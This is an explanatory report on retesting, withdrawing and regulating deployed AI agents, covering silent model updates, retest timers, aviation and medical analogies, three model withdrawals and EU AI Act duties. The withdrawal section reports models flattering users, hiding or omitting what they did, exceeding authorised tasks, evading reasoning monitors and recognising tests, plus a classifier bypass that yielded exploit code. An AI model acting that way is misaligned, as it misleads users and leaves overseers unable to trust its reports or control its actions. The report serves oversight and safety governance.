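A company that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. It can request a fixed version and ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates. Even then, the supplier might alter the safety filters, default settings or hosting software around the model. Hsu and colleagues count the hosting service as part of the deployment's identity, so a change of host may call for new tests even if the model's name stays the same.

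To detect unannounced changes, the company can collect several thousand old tickets, record the approved agent's decision on each, and rerun a random 50 every day. Some decisions will change by chance. In Ku and Siddiqui's comparison, about 2% of decisions changed when the same model repeated a case. At that rate, one of the 50 decisions would change each day on average. If the company investigates whenever at least five change in a day, it can expect a false alarm about once every 300 days.

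If a silent update raises the share of changed decisions to 10%, the check has a 57% chance of detecting it on any one day and a 92% chance within three days. The check would usually miss an update that changes one decision in 1,000. It also would not reveal a new weakness to planted notes unless the old tickets contained some, so the company should include attacks in the collection. The company also has to run the tickets on a copy of the agent that cannot pay refunds.

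The same comparison helps to classify announced updates. If the supplier calls an update minor but it changes a tenth of the agent's decisions, the company should treat it as major.

### Retesting on a timer

The simplest way to find unnoticed changes is to repeat the tests at fixed intervals. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) builds repeated testing into a registry, the catalogue in which a company lists its agents. In this design, an agent moves from draft to approved, published, deprecated and retired. Each move requires test results, and publication also requires a person's consent.

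Their example policy retests any published agent whose last evaluation is more than seven days old. If the agent passes, its timer restarts; otherwise, the registry marks it as deprecated. The agent keeps its published status while the tests run, so the seven-day limit is a review date rather than an expiry date. In their example of a demotion, an agent that fails gets 30 days before retirement so that its users can switch to another. That may suit an agent that has become less helpful, but it is too slow for one that has started paying wrong refunds. For critical failures, such as a data breach, the design sends the agent straight back to draft.

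Kang and Wang tried the registry with six agents for personnel and compliance questions. No agent went seven days without an evaluation during the trial, so they backdated some evaluations and confirmed that the software flagged them. This shows the timer works, but not that seven days is the right interval or that weekly tests find real declines.

The trial also showed weaknesses in automatic tests. One agent passed its first evaluation with a correctness score of 80%, although the stated minimum was 90%. The model behind it scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but 0.22 in longer conversations, so whether it passed depended on which tests the company used. The main test set was also small, with 15 single-question cases. By the method used earlier for clean trials, an agent that passes all 15 could still have a failure rate of about 18%, so repeating this test every week would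 mostly catch large declines.

### Does evidence decay at a measurable rate?

Instead of choosing seven days or 180, a company might measure how quickly its evidence goes out of date. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that this should determine the interval. They illustrate the idea with an exponential formula:

*C*(*t*) ≈ *C*₀ · e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

*C*₀ is the confidence that the evidence justified when it was new, at time *t*₀, and λ is the rate at which that confidence decays. The company retests once confidence falls below a preset threshold. If confidence starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80, confidence reaches the threshold after ln(0.95/0.80)/λ, or about 0.172/λ. The schedule therefore depends almost entirely on λ. At a decay rate of 1% a week, the company would retest after about 17 weeks, and at 5% a week, after about three and a half.

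Srivastava and Sah suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a stable classifier might keep its approval for years, while an agent in a changing market might need a new one within weeks. They say that the formula is not derived from anything and that real decay is often sudden, for example when a regulation changes. The formula also fits poorly with their more general account, in which confidence returns over time to the level justified without any evidence. That level may be fairly high for a nearly harmless agent, but the formula always falls to zero.

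There appears to be no published estimate of λ for a working agent, and researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 concerned this question, while 105 concerned the agents' behaviour.

A company could try to estimate the rate from its own renewals. Suppose it repeats 40 tests after 90 days and six no longer give an acceptable result. If tests fail at a constant rate, λ is −ln(34/40)/90, or about 0.0018 a day, and half of all test results would be out of date after roughly a year. But with only 40 tests, a 95% interval for this half-life runs from about six months to nearly three years.

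The average could also obscure the cause of the failures. If the six tests failed only after model updates, the company needs to retest after each update more than it needs a shorter interval. Test results become less reliable over time because unrecorded changes accumulate, such as new customer habits or new attacks. A company with good change records can therefore rely less on fixed expiry dates. A decay rate estimated for one agent may also be useless for another with a different supplier, or for the same agent after its customers change.

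### What aviation, federal security and medicine have tried

Other fields have had to decide when an old approval still holds. Aviation has detailed rules for the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains how the standard DO-330 treats a tool that has already qualified for such use:

- If the tool, its requirements, its records and its operating environment are all the same, the earlier qualification remains valid.
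- If only the environment has changed, it remains valid provided that the applicant can show that the new environment is equivalent and the requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant analyses the effects of the change and repeats the affected parts of the qualification.

DO-330 puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A company could apply this rule to its suppliers by treating an update as a change in behaviour until the company's own tests show otherwise. The size of a change matters less than in R-BED's table, because the decision depends on whether the change affects the connection between the tool's output and the safety objective. Even a tiny change can therefore require new tests. This is a better principle, but it takes more work to apply. A company can use R-BED's table to decide which changes someone must review, and then check in each review whether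 the change affects that connection.

The standard fits agents poorly because an agent's environment keeps changing. New customers write new tickets every day, and nobody can show that next month's tickets will be equivalent to last month's. Aviation rules also assume that software gives the same output for the same input. Zietsman accepts that the rules don't work for AI systems and proposes applying them only to the written instructions that govern an agent, such as its prompt. A prompt is a fixed text, so reviewers can check whether it says when it expires, but even a complete prompt isn't evidence that the agent follows it.

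US federal agencies approve computer systems both with and without an end date. A senior official accepts the security risk of running a system, usually until a stated date. Under NIST's 2018 guidance, the official can drop the end date if continuous monitoring keeps them sufficiently informed. They then review the risk at set intervals and after significant events. This avoids a rush of paperwork every few years and lets the official use recent data instead of an old file.

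Removing the expiry date from an agent's approval would be risky unless monitoring can detect bad decisions as well as security faults. An agent may refuse valid claims while every password and access control works correctly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI took about eight weeks or longer to notice some of their models' unauthorised actions, so few companies should assume that their monitoring can replace an expiry date.

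The US Food and Drug Administration can approve certain changes to an AI-enabled medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan stating which changes it may make and how well the device must still perform. A change outside those limits needs a new submission. Zietsman considers this arrangement the closest existing counterpart to an expiry condition for AI. Mirto and colleagues note that the agency's guidance on these plans is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

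The refund agent's approval record could contain a similar plan. It might let staff edit help pages and reply templates without a new release decision, as long as the agent still passes 200 standard cases, including some with planted notes. The plan would not cover any change to the refund limit. Staff could then make routine edits quickly, and the person who approves the agent could concentrate on more serious changes.

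The method works best when the manufacturer controls each change and can measure the result. A device that detects one disease has a narrow task, and doctors can check its accuracy against confirmed diagnoses. A company that rents a general-purpose model doesn't control the supplier's updates, and one update can affect every task. Advance approval for the supplier to replace the model would be too broad, because no short list of tests covers everything a replacement could affect.

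### How often AI developers retest their models

The largest AI developers face the same question about their own models, mainly for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones, using information no more than 30 days old at publication. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, the analysis is due within 30 days.

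These deadlines govern how often Anthropic reports. The policy requires test results for each model in a report but sets no interval for repeating any particular test, so a current report could rely partly on older tests.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic's earlier rule required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements such as additional training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used for training with improvements in efficiency, so doubling both makes a fourfold increase. The six-month limit addressed small changes that add up. Anthropic counted these in months because it had no better way to measure their effect.

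A threshold based on computing power made some sense for deciding when to test a newly trained model. It is much less useful for an agent, because a company can give an existing model access to payments without further training.

As of December 2025, the other policies in the same survey used a mix of dates and triggers. Microsoft committed to an initial check of its models at least every six months, with deeper tests for any that showed frontier capabilities. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed for quarterly evaluations, or earlier ones if performance had increased sixfold. Google DeepMind and Amazon tied new assessments to significant changes in capability. OpenAI's policy also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further.

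Some of these rules may have since changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework in August.

None of these tests can show whether a company's refund agent still follows the refund policy, so the company should still run its own retests on schedule, or sooner if the developer's latest report gives it reason to. For example, if a developer finds that a model has become better at evading monitors, a company that uses the model should repeat its monitoring tests without waiting for the approval to expire.

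## What happened when released AI models were withdrawn or reversed?

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using in ChatGPT. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order from the US government. By contrast, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, before any customer depended on it.

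These cases concern the models themselves, whereas in the Replit case a customer restored a database. None of the models was an agent with one fixed job, but companies build agents on such models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lost access to Fable 5 in the suspension. Three cases from two large developers can't show how often withdrawals go well.

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
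|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | User feedback and internal monitoring | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Internal tests |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The US Commerce Department, with Anthropic deciding how to comply | OpenAI |
| Time to act | About two days from full release to a first fix, and two more to finish the rollback | Hours after the order | Before release |
| What users had instead | A changed prompt, then an earlier GPT-4o | Older Claude models | The existing GPT-6 Astra |
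| Condition for return | None published | The government had to lift its order | A later model had to meet OpenAI's own standard |

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

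OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

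OpenAI tested the combined model. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

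The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, but training had pushed the model towards answers that earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial, and a longer trial with the same measures would probably have given the same result. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

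OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored user feedback and its own data for the next two days. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

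A rollback can therefore take a day even for a company that owns both versions and has many engineers. If the refund agent kept paying wrong refunds at the provider's cap of £400 an hour, it would pay out up to £9,600 during a 24-hour rollback. The company should disable the refund tool before restoring the old version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account added the testers' unease and the lack of a sycophancy test, which are more useful details for anyone who approves releases. In that account, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trial looks good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress, not to block releases. It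 also planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

GPT-4o was answering questions in a chat, so restoring the old version removed most of the problem, though not the effects on anyone who had already acted on its advice. The same error would be worse in an agent. Customers would probably give high ratings to a refund agent that approved every claim, so it would score better in a satisfaction trial than a version that followed the policy. The company could detect the fault only with measures that don't depend on pleasing the customer, such as the ledger or a sample of decisions that staff grade against the policy. If an experienced employee says the agent seems too generous, the company can check 100 of its refunds before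 release, which takes a day at most.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off everyone's access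 to both models. Its other models stayed available.

The warning came from Amazon researchers, who had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government had so far described its evidence only verbally. A developer that has to suspend a model without knowing exactly why can't start fixing it.

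The government apparently asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing the order. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState, relays an official's statement to Axios that the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5.

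The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

### What the repair achieved

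Anthropic retested the reported behaviour on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from attackers, because they could get it from other models.

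The disagreement is partly about what a bypass proves. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and concluded that the Amazon technique had reached only tasks inside it.

Such a bypass is more worrying if the same technique could also unlock something much more dangerous. A single over-limit refund justifies stopping the refund agent because it shows that a fixed rule has failed. But a technique that gets a borderline request past a classifier may fail with an obviously dangerous one. Anthropic found that this technique exposed none of the model's unusual cyber capabilities, and no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and on 12 June officials may not have known what else the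 technique could unlock.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, which the engineers already knew about when they built the classifier. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the information in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

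The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

This matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent makes many requests in one task. Suppose the classifier blocks one harmless request in 200. A person who asks a single question would rarely notice, but an agent that makes 100 harmless requests to finish a coding task has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A weaker model would then do part of the task. A company that approves an agent built on Fable 5 is in effect approving two models, so it should test both and record which one handled each step.

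### Was the order justified?

The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and are meant to govern things like an advanced AI model with both civilian and military uses. A further, practical argument is that if officials wait for proof that a bypass is dangerous, the proof may come from an attack.

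Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein also objects more broadly that no coherent legal framework determines when the government may use this power or what standard it must apply, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that the order did not match one of the rules it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

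Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that one narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers, since every safeguard in use has some weakness of this kind.

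Anthropic's finding about weaker models is the strongest point against the order, or at least against its length. A short stop while officials checked whether the technique exposed anything new would be easy to defend. The case for continuing weakened once tests showed that it exposed nothing new, unless the government had evidence that it has not published. The order's breadth is harder to defend, however long the order lasted, because an attacker's nationality has little to do with whether a bypass works.

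### Why Anthropic could not block only some users

Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a US law firm, argues that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. Anthropic does not collect this information, partly to protect users' privacy, so it could not exclude only the people the order covered.

Nationality data on account holders would have solved only part of the problem, because many customers are companies, and one company account can serve staff of many nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees and contractors might also reach a restricted model through internal tools and autonomous agents. To restrict access by nationality, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to do the same inside their own systems, and few could have done that on a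 Friday evening.

Mythos 5 was restored first to a limited group of US organisations. Selective access worked better for it than for Fable 5 because the government could approve a list of about 100 names, and nobody could draw up a similar list of Fable 5's users.

A company with a refund agent can prepare for this by listing the groups it might one day have to exclude, such as customers in one country, children or business accounts. It can then check which of these its systems can already distinguish. It usually knows a customer's country from the delivery address, and a switch that turns the agent off by country is easy to build. Collecting passport details in case a government asks for them would create a much larger risk than it removes.

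### What customers' agents could run on

Anthropic's customers had to find every place where their systems used the two models. Greenberg Traurig advises them to check alternative model names, the rules that route requests, and what the software does when a request fails, as well as the obvious settings. Software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model is especially exposed, because it could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to switch. The firm also recommends recording when access to each model stopped and which model replaced it.

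Opus 4.8 was an obvious replacement, but Greenberg Traurig points out that internal policies, promises to customers or industry rules may require a review before a company switches models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so a company that had already moved its refund agent to it probably still had the previous configuration and recent test results, and could go back the same evening. A company that had designed a new agent around Fable 5 had no tested configuration to go back to and would have had to choose between an untested model and human staff.

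Preparation mattered more because the order arrived after office hours in Washington and late in the evening in Europe. An agent might have been halfway through a task. Anthropic apologised for the disruption in its announcements but didn't explain what happened to tasks in progress. Customers would have to find and finish such tasks themselves, using a record that doesn't depend on the suspended model.

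A fallback model from the same supplier would have been enough in this case, since the order named only two models. It would not help if the supplier lost its whole service or an order covered all its models. A second supplier gives better protection, but the company has to keep testing a second configuration that it may never use. For the refund agent, human staff and a web form may be cheaper.

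### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

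These faults apply more to agents than to chatbots. A refund agent with both would be hard to supervise, because it might change a customer's account without permission and omit the change from its summary. The decision also fits OpenAI's rule, adopted after the GPT-4o update, that bad behaviour can block a launch, although one decision isn't enough evidence that the rule caused it.

Stopping a model before release is much less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, and nobody had to be moved, warned or compensated. However, pre-release tests can only catch the faults they look for, and the GPT-4o update passed the tests that OpenAI had at the time. A model held back from customers can also still do harm. One that OpenAI never intended to release intruded into Australian government websites.

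OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. OpenAI had also improved the isolation of its research environments. It also tightened the limits on help with cybersecurity, and accepts that this makes the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some permitted security work.

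The new model does not clearly fix both of the faults that Jain named. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the report's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure work as an agent. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is milder than hiding an unauthorised action, but it also concerns honest reporting, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause at release. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how much better the new model is than the one OpenAI cancelled.

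Equal test scores may also be less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does in use, and thezvi concludes that similar scores probably mean OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can recognise a test without changing what it does. A company using the model still has good reason to compare the agent's summaries with the log of its tool calls. If the warehouse system was down and the refund agent paid without checking a return, the log will contain the failed request even if the summary omits it.

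### Conditions for coming back

OpenAI set its own standard for the Astra models and judged whether they met it, while Anthropic had to satisfy a government whose requirements it did not know at first. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's models, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a controlled technology reaches people who should not have it.

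When it returned, Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond repairing one bypass. It promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, report serious bypasses and misuse quickly, and supply computing capacity for joint research. Anthropic describes these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work and partly as new proposals, and it is unclear whether the government required any of them. If ending a suspension can involve negotiating other matters, customers can't predict how long it will last from the repair time alone.

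A shared scale for bypasses could make such decisions more predictable. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. Anthropic would begin countermeasures against bypasses in the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

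To work as a stop condition, the scale would need a threshold for each response, such as the score at which a developer blocks one kind of request and the score at which it suspends the model. It would also need a scorer who doesn't profit from a low score. The developer could then state in advance what score a repaired model would need before it could return.

A company that uses a suspended model needs its own condition for switching back, because the model's return doesn't show that the company's agent still works. Fable 5 came back with a different safety classifier, which is a reason to repeat tests. The company could rerun its standard tickets, count how many requests go to Opus 4.8, and check that those requests still produce correct refunds. If the fallback handled refunds well for 19 days, the company may have no reason to switch back.

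## What do laws and official rules require?

When a suspended model returns, its users mostly decide for themselves whether to switch back. Binding AI rules tend to cover developers of the largest models, or a limited group of uses that the European Union classes as high-risk. An agent that pays refunds for an online shop falls under neither category. Many other official documents are voluntary codes, guidance or bills that have not passed.

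### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds and uses a refund agent based on another company's model is usually both a provider and a deployer. The model's developer has separate duties.

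The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services among these uses. Shop refunds are not a high-risk use, but the company's agent would probably become high-risk if it also judged which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

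The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without those standards, a company cannot easily prove that it meets the requirements. But the delay also means that, until December 2027, the high-risk rules don't require the provider of an agent that screens job applicants to include a way to stop it.

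According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement covers only three sections of the Act. The articles on monitoring plans and serious incidents are in a different chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is postponed, so they probably have little practical effect yet.

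| Article | Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design the system so that people can stop it | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Monitor the system, suspend its use if necessary, keep logs | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI | Mainly the provider | August 2026 |
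| 72 | Run a monitoring system based on a written plan | Provider | Formally August 2026, in practice probably with the high-risk rules |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | Formally August 2026, in practice probably with the high-risk rules |

### Monitoring, correcting and stopping a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider tell whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, must cover its interaction with other AI systems. This would include a refund agent passing work to a warehouse agent, if the refund agent were high-risk.

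The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission would have set a compulsory template for this plan. The Omnibus replaced the compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months before their other duties begin. A voluntary template lets a provider fit the plan to its own system, but makes plans harder to compare. The article requires no particular threshold, checking interval or maximum detection delay.

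The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to think that its system breaks the rules. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The Future of Life Institute lists the postponed dates beside its copy of the article.

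Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers too must suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system may present such a risk, even if they are following the instructions. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is a low standard of evidence, which suits severe harms, but it sets no numerical threshold, so two managers could look at the same four complaints and disagree about whether they had reason to suspend the agent.

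Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic found after 72 days. They would not have covered all eleven months that a gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards went unnoticed.

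The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The requirement for a safe state is useful for agents because it rules out a stop button that halts an agent after it has cancelled a customer's order but before it has issued the refund. But the article sets no time limit and does not mention queued jobs, delegated agents or credentials. The right to reverse an output is also of little use once that output has triggered a payment.

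### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count. A batch of wrong £30 refunds would not normally qualify.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, lists shorter limits of ten days if the system may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The national authority then has seven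 days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, and immediately. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields notes that 24 hours without an answer is enough to trigger this. A company that buys an agent therefore needs an incident contact at the provider who answers on weekends, and staff who could write the report.

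The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins conclude from the draft's examples that the Commission has a broad view of what companies must report. In sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the draft would limit reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights.

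### When a changed agent counts as a new one

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count. The US has a similar arrangement for medical devices.

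The test depends on the effect of a change, not its size, as in the aviation rules for software tools. The Act does not specify how to measure that effect and has no explicit limit on small changes that add up.

A customer can also become a provider by substantially modifying someone else's system or giving it a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that buys a general office agent and sets it to rank job applicants takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for such a clause before putting an agent to a new use.

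Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Only the first unit has to be on the market by then, so a provider can keep selling the same design afterwards. The original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

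This exemption may not last long for agents, because suppliers withdraw models after a median of about 16 months. If the replacement model affects whether an agent meets the requirements, the agent loses the exemption. Until then, the provider has a reason to avoid improvements that would bring the agent under the full rules, including some that could make it safer.

### What the Commission can do about models

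Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to The Next Web, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

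The Omnibus also put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. These would normally include a coding agent from OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to keep its data, and withdraw a system from the market. It can also impose daily penalties to make a company comply.

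A retailer that builds a refund agent on a rented model is still supervised by its national authority. A fault in the agent could therefore involve two regulators if it is not yet clear whether the model or the retailer's prompt caused it.

### The EU Code of Practice

Model developers can choose to follow the Code of Practice as a way to meet their binding duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, covers models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could cause very large-scale harm. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

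The chapter has counterparts to most parts of a plan for after release:

- **Trigger points (Measure 1.2).** Developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose and justify themselves. These can depend on time, computing power, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. A full risk assessment is due before release and whenever an update to the Model Report is required.
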